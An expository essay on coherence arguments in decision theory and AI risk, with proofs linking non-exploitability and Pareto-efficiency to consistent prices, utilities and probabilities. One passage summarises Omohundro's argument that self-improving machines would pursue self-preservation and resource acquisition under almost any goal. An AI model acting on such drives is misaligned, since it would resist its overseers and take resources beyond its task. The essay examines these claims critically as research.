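# Resource-based coherence arguments: does an agent that never wastes a tradeable good act as a maximizer?

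## The claim, and why it needs a resource

Coherence arguments are part of decision theory and, since about 2007, of the debate over AI risk. They try to show that an agent that doesn't throw away things it wants acts as if it were maximizing a single numerical score, a much stronger claim than the premise. The resource-based version starts from a good such as money or energy. According to this version, if the agent never gives up any of that good for nothing, its choices must fit together as though it valued everything else at consistent amounts of that good.

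In the usual illustration, an agent with a pepperoni pizza will pay $1 to swap it for mushroom, then $1 to swap mushroom for anchovy, then $1 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. After three trades it has a pepperoni pizza again and $3 less. Its tastes haven't changed, so it will make the same trades again. Decision theorists call this a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to the same outcome with less money. The agent only has to pay for one of the swaps. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, it pays a penny for one swap and makes the other two for free.

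People can get into this position for reasons that don't seem foolish. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a job candidate in 1955 who can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. To the candidate, one step up in rank seems worth $500 a year, but two steps don't seem worth $1,000. The candidate therefore prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. A dean who charges $20 a swap collects $60 by returning the candidate to the original job in three swaps, and can then repeat them.

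### The terms

In this literature, preferring X to Y usually means being disposed to choose X when both are on offer. Bales (2023) adopts this reading in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* because the aim there is to predict what a machine would do, whatever goes on inside it. The outcome is what the agent's preferences are about, leaving aside how much money it holds; in the pizza case, the outcome is the topping. The resource is a good that the agent wants more of, other things equal, and can trade for changes of outcome.

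A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent prefers. The pizza agent has no such function over toppings, because mushroom would have to score above pepperoni, anchovy above mushroom, and pepperoni above anchovy, which would put pepperoni above itself. The numbers need not correspond to anything in the agent's head. Their absolute size means nothing, since, as Yudkowsky points out, doubling them all leaves every choice the same.

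Most real choices involve uncertainty, so the theory also covers lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a closed box with an even chance of pepperoni or anchovy. Its expected utility is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

EU(lottery) = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome)

A more orderly eater might score pepperoni 0, mushroom 1 and anchovy 3. A box equally likely to hold pepperoni or anchovy then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so this eater would trade a sure mushroom pizza for it. If anchovy scored only 1.5, the box's expected utility would be 0.75 and the eater would keep the mushroom. The eater ranks the toppings the same way in both cases, so choices involving lotteries depend on the spacing of the scores as well as their order. An expected utility maximizer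 is an agent that always picks the available option with the highest expected utility.

One option dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. In an example from Yudkowsky, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she had made no trades, she would have had three more apples and the same number of oranges. Not trading therefore dominates her trades, however she values apples against oranges, as long as apples are worth something to her. An option that no available alternative dominates is called Pareto-efficient.

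### Any behaviour maximizes something

Every agent maximizes some utility function, so "an agent that doesn't maximize utility loses money" is too loose a summary of the pizza story to have any content.

Bales shows this with an agent that swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. It trades like the pizza agent, but its preferences may depend on the time. Suppose it prefers a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. These preferences are not circular, and each trade gave the agent what it wanted.

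Any agent can be described as a perfect maximizer by assigning utility 1 to exactly what it did and 0 to everything else. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), gives the example of a creature that just twitches. She discusses this as Rohin Shah's objection, but notes that others had made the underlying observation earlier. Bales concludes that "this AI will maximize expected utility" is no prediction at all unless we also know something about which utility functions the AI might have.

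Philosophers who work on money pumps also faced this problem. An agent with circular preferences could insist that a pizza it bought back is different from one it never gave up, and so deny that it ended up where it started. Gustafsson blocks this reply by counting two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. That rule is reasonable in a theory of how one ought to choose, but it helps less with predicting a machine, which might act on distinctions that no rational agent ought to care about.

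### What the resource adds

The resource version deals with triviality by settling two things in advance. The outcomes are toppings, with no dates or histories. The measure is dollars, and more dollars are better. Now suppose the pizza agent starts with $10 and has a utility function U over pairs of topping and money. It paid for each swap willingly, so each new position must score higher than the one before:

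U(pepperoni, $10) < U(mushroom, $9) < U(anchovy, $8) < U(pepperoni, $7)

This chain ranks pepperoni with $7 above pepperoni with $10. No utility function can do this if more money is better for the same topping. The trades therefore show that either the agent has no utility function over toppings and dollars, or dollars are not a resource for it. The dated utility function still exists, but it is not a function of toppings and dollars alone, as the claim requires.

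The claim can now be false of a particular system, which makes it worth testing, but someone must first correctly identify the outcomes and the resource. A person who swaps pizzas because swapping is fun has lost nothing in their own view, and the dated description may well be the true one for them. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, who has defended the resource reply, also requires that more of the resource be better and that amounts of it add up. The triviality objection still applies to anyone who argues from consistency alone, without first saying what the agent cares about.

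### Pumps and waste

"Never gives the resource up for nothing" can mean two different things.

It can mean that the agent would not accept any series of trades that is a money pump. This condition is called non-exploitability, and the pizza agent fails it.

It can also mean that the agent wastes none of the resource. Its use of the resource is then Pareto-efficient, so it never pays more for an outcome than it had to. An agent that goes through a money pump is wasteful in this sense, since it could have refused the trades and kept its $3. But an agent can also waste money without being pumped. Suppose an agent wants to swap pepperoni for mushroom and can do so for either $1 or $3. If it takes the $3 offer, it wastes $2, even if its limits on what it will pay for each swap are consistent and nobody could lead it round in a circle.

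An agent can also waste a resource without anyone else gaining it. Yudkowsky suggests treating the lost penny as standing for the time spent moving pizza slices around: "That time was burned, and nobody else has it now." Wentworth gives the example of the bacterium *E. coli*, which cannot sign contracts or consider arbitrary trades. If its metabolism is inefficient, the wasted energy probably leaves as heat.

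This is why Wentworth separates two kinds of theorem that people often run together. A representation theorem establishes that one can describe certain preferences or behaviour in a certain way, for example as expected utility maximization. The best-known case is the one John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It applies to any agent whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions:

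- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up a sure B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when that chance is low enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble containing A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

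Any agent that meets this theorem's conditions acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. The theorem includes no resource and no penalty for an agent that breaks one of the conditions.

Wentworth uses "coherence theorem" to mean a theorem about Pareto-inefficiency. If the choices an agent makes at different times, in different places or through different parts of itself don't fit together, the agent could have done better on some count without doing worse on any other. Exploitation is a special case of this inefficiency. Wentworth considers Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences, clearly a representation theorem and arguably a coherence theorem too.

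### Why people argue about it

The connection with AI goes back to Steve Omohundro, who ran a company working on self-improving AI. His *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) summarizes an argument that his paper *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) sets out in full. He saw that a list of axioms was a weak basis for predictions, because a machine that evolved in some complicated way might have no reason to obey them. He thought it would be much stronger to show that a machine loses resources by breaking them.

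Anything an agent might want to do takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do useful work). Omohundro defined a vulnerability as "something that burns up your resources with no benefit from your perspective". His example was a driver who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley, and who therefore drives in circles. He then stated a theorem that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent, with a utility function, probabilities for its beliefs, and choices that maximize expected utility. His examples include both conditions, but he doesn't comment on the difference. The driver wastes fuel with nobody else involved, while a gambler in the same talk loses money to a bookie whichever way the roulette wheel spins.

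The rest of Omohundro's case was a prediction that a self-improving machine would look for its own vulnerabilities, including ones it had never encountered, and fix them. Evolution, by contrast, removes irrational behaviour only in situations that come up. As an example, he recalled a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper day after day for a month. From his prediction he derived four "drives" that such a machine would have under almost any goal: to use resources efficiently, to preserve itself, to acquire more resources and to find creative new ways of reaching its ends. Even a machine built to play chess would eventually try to build a spaceship to reach the resources in space. He allowed that a designer could give a system goals that override a drive, at some economic cost.

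Yudkowsky reached a similar view ten years later. He wrote that if we could not catch a machine intelligence visibly running in circles, expected utility would be the one obvious candidate for describing it, at least approximately. He acknowledged in a footnote that his demonstrations were "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", and he pointed to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as an actual coherence theorem. Wald proved that, under stated conditions, every undominated decision rule maximizes expected utility for some prior probabilities.

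In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that none of the theorems people cite supports the inference. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's is about losses. Wald's is about dominated strategies, but it assumes the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and Thornley argued that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies too. Bales also rejected the argument as it stands that year, but allowed that a weaker one might work, in which the threat of exploitation pushes AI systems some way towards expected utility maximization. Even Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments at book length, has them for only three of the four conditions, and offers something that is almost a money pump for the fourth, continuity.

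The dispute is partly about words. Thornley uses "coherence theorem" to mean a theorem that any agent that is not an expected utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies, while Wentworth uses the term more loosely. A modest theorem about prices and toppings could be sound even if the general theorem Omohundro announced does not exist.

Given some assumptions about the resource, proofs and counterexamples can settle what follows from non-exploitability and what follows from the absence of waste. Formal models of planning can help assess whether an agent's environment would ever reveal an inconsistency. Evidence about actual systems comes from experiments on people and language models, and from some observations of AI agents that handle money. Inferring power-seeking from consistent prices requires separate evidence.

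## Proofs: from no losing cycle to consistent prices

The modest theorem about prices and toppings has a short proof. Take a finite list of outcomes. For any two outcomes x and y, let c(x,y) be the agent's reservation price, the most it will pay to move from x to y. The price is negative if the agent must be paid to move. Assume for now that c(x,y) doesn't depend on how much money the agent has.

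A trader who knows these prices can charge the agent exactly c(x,y) for each move. Leading the agent from x to y, then to z, then back to x brings in

c(x,y) + c(y,z) + c(z,x)

A money pump is a cycle with a positive sum, such as the pizza agent's 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A non-exploitable agent has no such cycle of any length.

The theorem is that an agent is non-exploitable if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that for every pair of outcomes

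u(y) − u(x) ≥ c(x,y)

Such a function is a potential function, and it gives each move a list price. The list price is the difference between the function's values at the start and end of the move, whatever route the agent takes. The inequality means that the agent never pays more than the list price.

One half of the proof assumes a price list and shows that there is no losing cycle. Around any cycle, the list prices add up to zero because each outcome's number appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent pays no more than the list price at each step, so its total payment can't be positive.

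For the other half, suppose no cycle has a positive sum. To build the list, let u(y) be the largest sum of c over all paths that end at y, wherever they start, including the path with no moves, whose sum is 0. A largest sum exists because cutting a cycle out of a path never lowers its sum, so only paths that never repeat an outcome matter, and there are finitely many of those. Adding the move from x to y to the best path that ends at x gives a path that ends at y and has the sum u(x) + c(x,y). Since u(y) is the largest such sum, u(y) ≥ u(x) + c(x,y), which is the inequality we wanted.

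Computer scientists use the same result to find shortest routes. Har-Peled (2018), in *Network Flow V*, proves it for networks of one-way links whose lengths may be negative. Each length corresponds to a price with its sign flipped, so a money pump is a loop of negative total length. The notes also give a method for finding the loop with the lowest average length, in a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of outcomes times the number of possible trades. For a hundred outcomes that is about a million steps, so a computer with the agent's full list of reservation prices could find the pump that takes the most money per trade almost instantly.

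The result also holds for infinitely many outcomes. Economists know this version from a pricing problem reviewed in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* (Rochet, 2024). A seller intends a different bundle of goods for each type of customer and wants to set prices at which every type chooses its own bundle. Such prices exist if and only if passing the bundles along a ring of customers never raises their total value. This is the no-pump condition with customer types in place of outcomes. Rochet's original result generalized a theorem by the mathematician R. Tyrrell Rockafellar. Its only assumption about customers' preferences was that each customer's satisfaction is the value of the bundle minus the price, which is the same as assuming that prices don't depend on wealth.

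### How much the prices leave open

Suppose the pizza agent will still pay $1 to go from pepperoni to mushroom and $1 to go from mushroom to anchovy, but now must be paid $2.50 to go from anchovy back to pepperoni. No other swaps are available. The agent's net payment around the cycle is 1 + 1 − 2.5 = −0.5 dollars, so anyone who leads the agent around it loses 50 cents each time.

The recipe in the proof gives prices of $0 for pepperoni, $1 for mushroom and $2 for anchovy, but $0, $1.25 and $2.50 also work. Anchovy can be anywhere from $2 to $2.50 above pepperoni. It has to be at least $2 above because the agent would pay that much in total to go from pepperoni to anchovy in two steps, and it can't be more than $2.50 above because the agent would accept $2.50 to go back. Mushroom can be anywhere from $1 to $1.50 above pepperoni.

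The same reasoning works for any two outcomes. The smallest possible difference u(y) − u(x) is the most the agent would pay in total to get from x to y by any route. The largest possible difference is the least it would accept in total to go back. The largest minus the smallest is the bid-ask gap, counting indirect routes. Non-exploitability therefore guarantees at least one consistent set of prices, and a unique one only where the gap is zero.

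This makes the theorem weaker than it looks. Suppose the price list puts anchovy $2.25 above pepperoni, and someone offers the agent a direct swap for $2.10. An agent that maximized u plus money would accept. The theorem's agent may refuse, perhaps because $2 is the most it will ever pay for that swap, and still cannot be pumped. Every trade it makes leaves u plus money at least as high as before, but it can turn down trades that would raise the total. A later section works out how much the agent loses this way.

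If the gap is zero for every pair, the agent will reverse any move for exactly what it paid. A cycle run backwards then has the opposite sum. Neither sum can be positive, so both are zero, and the price of getting from x to y is the same by every route. The agent's own prices are therefore the list prices, and the list is unique apart from an arbitrary starting point. People usually draw this conclusion from the pizza story, but it needs the zero gap as an extra assumption.

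Another version covers agents that fail the test. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) starts with a consumer who buys 1 unit of one good and 2 of another when their unit prices are $1 and $2, respectively. When the prices are swapped, the consumer buys 2 units of the first good and 1 of the second. The consumer spends $5 each time, though the other bundle would have cost $4. A trader can sell the consumer the more expensive bundle each time and buy the cheaper one in the market. After two rounds, the trader has the same stock and $2 more.

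If the two bundles are worth the same to this consumer, each purchase wastes a dollar. If one is worth more, buying it wastes less and buying the other wastes more by at least the same amount, so the total is still at least $2. Lanier and colleagues prove that, for any record of purchases, the most a trader could have extracted equals the total waste under whichever well-behaved utility function makes that total smallest. Waste here is the gap between the highest available value of "utility minus cost" and the value the consumer got. So if a trader could have extracted only a little, the consumer came close to maximizing some utility function, at least over the purchases on record.

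### Exchange rates and continuous amounts

Some agents swap goods for goods at steady rates, as a currency dealer does. Rates multiply along a chain of trades, whereas prices add, but taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Suppose a dealer will give €0.90 for $1, £0.85 for €1 and $1.35 for £1. A customer who starts with $1 and makes all three trades ends with 0.90 × 0.85 × 1.35, or about $1.03. In logarithms, the sum is −0.105 − 0.163 + 0.300 = 0.032, which is positive, so the dealer is a money pump.

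If the dealer cuts the last rate to $1.30, the product falls to 0.9945 and its logarithm is slightly negative. The theorem now gives a function u for the logarithms. Undoing the logarithms gives each currency a positive value such that the dealer never hands over more value than it receives. A euro must be worth at least 0.85 × 1.30 = $1.105 and at most 1 ÷ 0.90 = $1.111. Any currency can serve as the unit, so none needs a special role, but we must assume that the dealer wants more of each.

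Rates for most goods change with how much of them the agent already has. Let r_i be the rate, in dollars per unit, at which the agent will buy or sell a little of good i, given everything else it holds. This builds in a zero gap. The cost of getting from one bundle to another is then the sum of many small payments along the way, which is a line integral. If no closed loop costs anything, the cost depends only on where the path starts and ends. We can then define u as the cost of reaching each bundle from some fixed starting point, and the rates are the gradient of u:

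r_i = ∂u/∂q_i

where q_i is the amount of good i. In other words, each rate is the amount by which u rises per extra unit of that good.

There is a simple test for smooth rates, which Suda (2007), in *Vilfredo Pareto and the Integrability Problem of Demand Functions*, gives along with the result on loops. A gradient of this kind exists exactly when, for every pair of goods,

∂r_i/∂q_j = ∂r_j/∂q_i

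Suppose an agent trades cheese and crackers for money. It always values a piece of cheese at $2, and it values a box of crackers at $2 plus $1 for each piece of cheese it has. Starting with neither, it buys a piece of cheese for $2 and then a box of crackers for $3. It then sells the cheese for $2. The crackers are now worth only $2 to it, so it sells them for $2. It again has neither good, and it is $1 poorer.

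The agent's mistake was to let cheese raise the value of crackers without letting crackers raise the value of cheese. If each raises the other's value by $1, the same round trip costs $2 + $3 and brings back $3 + $2. With x boxes of crackers and y pieces of cheese, the potential function is then u = 2x + 2y + xy. The general condition is that, for any two goods, each must affect the other's rate by the same amount.

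### When prices depend on wealth

A rich agent will usually pay more for a thing than a poor one, so a record of purchases made as an agent's wealth changes can look like a money pump when nothing is wrong. Suppose someone buys one pizza at $1, gets a pay rise, and later buys two pizzas at $2 each. The three pizzas cost $5. Buying two at the low price and one at the high price would have cost $4, so on the measure that Lanier and colleagues use, a trader could have pumped out $1. But the buyer's preferences may still be consistent, because a dollar was worth more to them before the pay rise.

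Sákovics (2012), in *Revealed cardinal preference*, proves that if the value of an extra dollar may vary from one purchase to the next, the model that adds utility to money fits exactly the same purchase data as the ordinary model of a shopper with a budget. Afriat's test, the usual check on such data, also lets this value vary. Sákovics adds that the value of a dollar is roughly constant over a short period. The simple theorem is therefore a fair approximation for small trades close together in time, but a poor one for an agent whose wealth changes a lot.

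Economists have worked on the general case, called the integrability problem, since Antonelli's monograph of 1886. Money is one more good in the bundle. At each bundle, the agent assigns a value g_i to a little more of good i, and only the ratios between these values matter. The agent accepts a small trade if, at its current values, it gains more than it gives up.

In 1946 the French mathematician Jean Ville proposed the matching no-pump condition: there must be no closed loop of small trades in which the agent counts every step as a strict improvement. Hosoya (2024), in *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization*, proves that the condition holds if and only if there is a utility function whose gradient is proportional to the agent's values:

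∂u/∂x_i = λ g_i for every good i

Here x_i is the amount of good i. Letting prices depend on wealth adds λ, a positive number that can differ from one bundle to another. An agent with such prices has no single dollar value for a mushroom pizza, but it ranks combinations of pizza and money consistently.

For smooth values, Ville's condition comes down to an equation that must hold at every bundle, for every choice of three goods i, j and k:

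g_i(∂g_j/∂x_k − ∂g_k/∂x_j) + g_j(∂g_k/∂x_i − ∂g_i/∂x_k) + g_k(∂g_i/∂x_j − ∂g_j/∂x_i) = 0

If there are only two goods, at least two of the labels i, j and k must be the same, and the terms cancel whatever the agent's values are, so two goods are always integrable. The example with crackers and cheese has three goods, because money counts as one. The left side of the equation is 1 with the lopsided values and 0 with the repaired ones.

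With two goods, the agent's values give a slope at each bundle. Following the slopes traces out an indifference curve, a line of bundles among which the agent would move without gain or loss. If the values vary smoothly, the curves never cross, and numbering them from low to high gives a utility function. With three goods, the values at each bundle give a small flat patch of swaps to which the agent is indifferent, and neighbouring patches can tilt so that they don't join up into a surface. An agent that steps from patch to patch, without ever making a swap it considers a loss, can then end up with less of everything than it started with. In 1950 the economist Paul Samuelson called such a consumer "easily cheated".

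In 1892 Vilfredo Pareto, a founder of modern demand theory, required the derivatives to match in a case with only two goods. Later economists called this a mistake because two goods need no condition. Suda argues that the requirement was right for what Pareto had in mind, a utility with measurable amounts. Two goods need no condition if we only want a ranking, but they do if we want amounts of value that add up along any path, as in the theorem with dollar prices.

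With three or more goods, the condition is hard to meet. Hosoya proves that the consistent assignments of values are then nowhere dense among all sufficiently smooth ones. Roughly, some slight change will always make consistent values inconsistent. An agent that is exactly non-exploitable over many goods therefore probably became so through its design or history rather than by luck. If its values are only slightly inconsistent, though, a trader may be able to take only a little from it on each loop.

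An observer rarely knows an agent's inner values and has to work from what it buys. Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa solved that version in 1971, and Border (2003), in *The “Integrability Problem”*, gives the theorem in full. It starts from a demand function, which lists how much the consumer buys of each good at every set of prices p and every income m. The consumer must spend the whole budget, and demand must vary smoothly, with a bounded response to income. The main conditions concern the Slutsky terms:

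σ_ij = ∂x_i/∂p_j + x_j ∂x_i/∂m

The first part measures how purchases of good i respond when the price of good j rises. The second corrects for the price rise also making the consumer poorer. A $1 rise costs someone who buys x_j units about x_j dollars, and the correction gives that money back. The theorem requires σ_ij = σ_ji for every pair of goods. This is path independence again. If several prices rise one after another, and the consumer is paid just enough to be no worse off, the total compensation mustn't depend on the order of the rises.

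In one of the examples that Border works through, a consumer always spends the same share of income on a good. Say the share is 40%, and let μ(p) be the income that keeps the consumer equally well off at price p. A small rise in the price costs the consumer the amount bought, 0.4μ/p, for each dollar of the rise, so

dμ/dp = 0.4μ/p

The solution has μ proportional to p^0.4, so if the price doubles, the consumer needs about 32% more income to be as well off as before. Completing the calculation recovers the utility function x^0.4 × y^0.6, where x is the amount of this good and y is the amount of everything else.

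Symmetry guarantees that a utility function exists, but the consumer may still fail to maximize it. Hurwicz and Richter (1979), in *Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory*, show that Ville's condition is equivalent to the symmetry condition and doesn't imply even the weak axiom of revealed preference. That axiom forbids a consumer from choosing A when B was affordable and then B when A was affordable. Hosoya's example is a consumer who values each of two goods in proportion to how much of it they already have. With both goods at $1 and a budget of $2, this consumer wants to trade unless they hold one of each, which is the worst way to spend the $2 by their own utility function. Yet nobody can lead them round a losing cycle. Hurwicz and Uzawa's theorem rules out such cases by also requiring the matrix of Slutsky terms to be negative semidefinite, which for a single good means that compensated demand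 never rises with its own price.

The weak axiom isn't enough without Ville's condition either. In 1960 David Gale constructed a demand function for three goods that satisfies the axiom but fits no preference ordering. Any two of its choices are compatible, and the contradiction appears only in a longer chain. Checking an agent's choices two at a time can therefore miss a cycle, as it would with the three pizza toppings. *On Gale’s Contribution in Revealed Preference Theory* (2022) identifies a gap in Gale's argument and fills it in three ways, one of which uses facts Gale had already established.

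### Prices for bets

So far the agent has always known what it was getting, but a bet pays different amounts in different states of the world. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti worked out what must be true of an agent's prices for bets if nobody can combine the bets into a sure loss for the agent. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2006), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Prevision and Asset Pricing*, compare his result with its counterpart in finance.

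De Finetti assumed that the agent names a fair price for each bet and will buy or sell any amount of it at that price, so there is no bid-ask gap. The agent must also accept any finite combination of bets that it would accept individually. This is the assumption about wealth applied to bets, because the bets an agent already holds don't affect what it will pay for the next one.

Suppose an agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow for 60 cents, and one that pays $1 if it doesn't for 50 cents. A bookmaker can sell the agent both tickets for $1.10 and pay out $1 whether or not it rains, so the agent loses 10 cents. If the two prices add up to $1, the bookmaker can't profit this way or by buying both tickets from the agent. De Finetti called prices coherent if no finite combination of bets guarantees the agent a loss of at least some fixed positive amount. With finitely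 many states, prices are coherent if and only if the states can be assigned probabilities that make every bet's price equal its expected payoff.

The proof is geometric. The agent's prices form a point with one coordinate for each bet, here (0.6, 0.5). The bets' payoffs in each state also form a point, (1, 0) for rain and (0, 1) for no rain. The expected payoffs under all possible probabilities are exactly the weighted averages of these state points. If the price point isn't one of these averages, some line (or plane, with more bets) separates it from all of them, and the coefficients of that line are the stakes that make the agent lose. Here the line is "first price plus second price equals a constant", so the stakes are one ticket of each kind.

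Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *What were you thinking?*, describe a result of this kind as a debate between a fund manager and a sceptic. The manager tries to find one probability distribution that explains every valuation, while the sceptic tries to find a combination of assets whose total valuation is higher than its payoff in every state. Exactly one of them can succeed.

Coherence leaves some prices undetermined, as in the pizza example. Suppose the weather can be dry, rainy or snowy, and the agent prices $1 on dry weather at 50 cents but has no other prices for the weather. Its price for $1 on snow can then be anything from 0 to 50 cents. Schervish and colleagues show that, in general, the lowest coherent price for a new bet is the agent's price for the most expensive combination of bets it has already priced that never pays more than the new one. The highest is its price for the cheapest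 combination that never pays less.

Financial economists use a slightly stricter condition, the absence of arbitrage. An arbitrage is a combination of assets that costs nothing, can't lose money and might make some. Suppose an agent prices the snow ticket at zero and gives it away. The agent passes de Finetti's test because it may not snow, so it isn't sure to lose. But whoever takes the ticket gets a chance of a dollar for free. The fundamental theorem of asset pricing is that prices admit no arbitrage if and only if they are expected payoffs under probabilities that are positive for every state that matters. The difference between a sure loss and a possible loss with no chance of gain resembles the difference between being pumped and being wasteful.

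An agent that won't both buy and sell at one price can be described by a range of probabilities. In an example from Gilboa and Samuelson, one asset pays 1 if global warming turns out one way, and another pays 1 if it turns out the other way. A manager values each at 0.4. Together they always pay 1, so no single probability justifies valuing the pair at 0.8. But suppose the manager thinks the first state's probability could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and values each asset at its lowest expected payoff in that range. Both are worth 0.4. By the same worst-case rule, the manager would want 0.6 to agree to pay out on either asset. The range of probabilities produces a bid-ask gap, like the 50 cents between the two prices for anchovy.

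Even if an agent's prices imply a unique set of probabilities, those may not be what it believes. In another example from Schervish and colleagues, there are three possible states, and for each one an agent will pay a third of a dollar for a ticket that pays $1 in that state. Its probabilities therefore seem to be equal. But a euro will be worth $1.10 in the first state, $1.20 in the second and $1.30 in the third. If the agent states its prices in euros for tickets that pay €1, consistency requires about €0.306, €0.333 and €0.361. Its beliefs are the same in both currencies, but a ticket that pays €1 in the third state is worth more because a euro is worth more there.

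The same thing happens with one currency if the agent needs money more in some states than in others. For small bets, the price of $1 in state s is

p(s)v(s) ÷ (sum over all states t of p(t)v(t))

where p is the agent's probability for a state and v is the value to it of an extra dollar in that state. Take a farmer who thinks there is a 20% chance of drought and for whom a dollar would be worth three times as much in a drought. The farmer's price for $1 in a drought is 0.2 × 3 ÷ (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1), or about 43 cents. A neighbour who puts the chance of drought at 43%, and who values a dollar equally either way, would name the same prices for every small bet on the weather. No record of those bets can tell the two apart. The theorem that Gilboa and Samuelson use avoids the problem because its payoffs are already in units of utility, or in money for someone who values every dollar equally.

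This matters for an example Wentworth has used to explain what coherence theorems are good for. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a certain date. One can work out the market's probability for each possible share price on that date from the prices of a series of such options. Suppose the share will end at a whole number of dollars, and that options to buy at $99, $100 and $101 cost $3.20, $2.60 and $2.10. Buying one $99 option and one $101 option and selling two $100 options creates a package that pays $1 if the share ends at exactly $100 and nothing otherwise. The package costs 3.20 − 5.20 + 2.10 = $0.10, so the implied probability is 10%, ignoring interest. Wentworth thinks many coherence theorems do basically the same thing, using the trade-offs an agent accepts instead of market prices.

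The calculation is sound, but the 10% is a product of probability and the value of money, like the farmer's 43 cents. If most investors would need money badly after a crash, the crash probability calculated from option prices will be higher than the one they believe. The product is enough to predict what an agent will pay for another small bet in the same circumstances, but not what it will pay if those circumstances change. If the farmer digs a well, a dollar in a drought becomes less valuable to them, and the price of the drought ticket falls from 43 cents towards 20. Someone who took the 43 cents to be the farmer's probability of drought would wrongly conclude that the farmer now thinks a drought is less likely.

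## Proofs: Pareto-efficient choices and the weights that support them

An agent that nobody can pump may still waste money, so another set of proofs starts from the stronger condition that it wastes none. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky uses the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who must decide whether to spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old when the money could save other people. Robert comes from a 2000 psychology experiment in which most subjects got angry at him for even considering the question. Yudkowsky gives him a budget of $100 million and a long list of options, such as a $100,000 dialysis machine that will save three lives.

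Suppose the hospital pays $1 million to save one life and refuses a $500,000 programme that would save three, at about $167,000 per life. Swapping the first programme for the second would save two more lives and leave $500,000 over, which is an improvement however the hospital weighs lives against money. An efficient hospital therefore seems to need a single price per life, so that it funds programmes that cost less than that per life and refuses those that cost more.

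Robert need not care about money for this to work, and Yudkowsky assumes that he doesn't. A dollar matters only because of the lives it could have saved elsewhere. Robert need not have a price in mind either. He might consider it taboo to think of one, and adjust his choices until he can't find a way to save more lives. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, with none in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

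Swapping one whole programme for another isn't always a clear improvement, though. Suppose the hospital funds a $1 million programme that saves four lives, at $250,000 each, and refuses a $300,000 programme that would save two, at $150,000 each. A full swap frees $700,000 but loses two lives, so it isn't clearly better. If the hospital can instead shrink the first programme by 30%, it frees $300,000 and loses 1.2 lives on average, and the other programme saves two. So the mismatch in prices is certainly waste only if the hospital can fund part of a programme. If it must fund each programme in full or not at all, an efficient choice may have no consistent price per life.

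### From an efficient choice to a set of weights

The general result applies to any agent that cares about several things. We can describe each option by a list of numbers that measure how well it does on each of them. For the hospital, the numbers are lives saved and money left. The option set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members, as it does when the hospital can scale its programmes up and down.

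The theorem is that if the option set is convex, every Pareto-efficient option x has supporting weights. These are numbers w₁, w₂ and so on, none of them negative and not all of them zero, such that for every available option y

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ≥ w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …

On a chart with lives saved along the bottom and money left up the side, the available options fill a region whose upper-right edge bulges outward. An efficient option is a point on that edge. Any option better in both respects would lie above and to the right of the point, and that quadrant contains no options. Because the region bulges outward, a straight line can pass through the point with the region on one side and the quadrant on the other. The steepness of the line is the price, in money, of saving one more life.

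The proof uses the set D of all points that are better than x in every respect. D and the set of options are both convex, and they have no point in common because x is efficient. Some line therefore separates them (or some plane, if there are three respects), which means that there are weights, not all zero, for which no option has a higher weighted sum than any point in D. None of the weights can be negative, because D contains points with as much as we like of any one thing, and a negative weight on that thing would give some of those points lower weighted sums than the options. D also contains points as close as we like to x, and their weighted sums approach that of x, so no option can have a higher weighted sum than x. Mathematicians call the line or plane through x a supporting hyperplane.

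A hospital has $10 million and three programmes that it can fund in part. The first saves a life for every $100,000, up to $2 million. The second saves a life for every $500,000, up to $3 million, and the third a life for every $1 million, up to $5 million. If the hospital funds all of the first two and none of the third, it saves 26 lives and has $5 million left. At $700,000 per life, this is worth 26 × $0.7 million + $5 million = $23.2 million, compared with $22 million for funding only the first programme and $21.7 million for funding all three. The same choice is optimal at any price per life from $500,000 to $1 million. If the hospital had stopped halfway through the second programme, only a price of exactly $500,000 would support its choice.

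The converse can fail when some weights are zero. If every weight is positive, an option with the highest weighted sum must be efficient, because any option that dominated it would have a higher sum. But if the hospital gives money zero weight, it could fund every programme, throw away the remaining money and still achieve the highest possible weighted sum.

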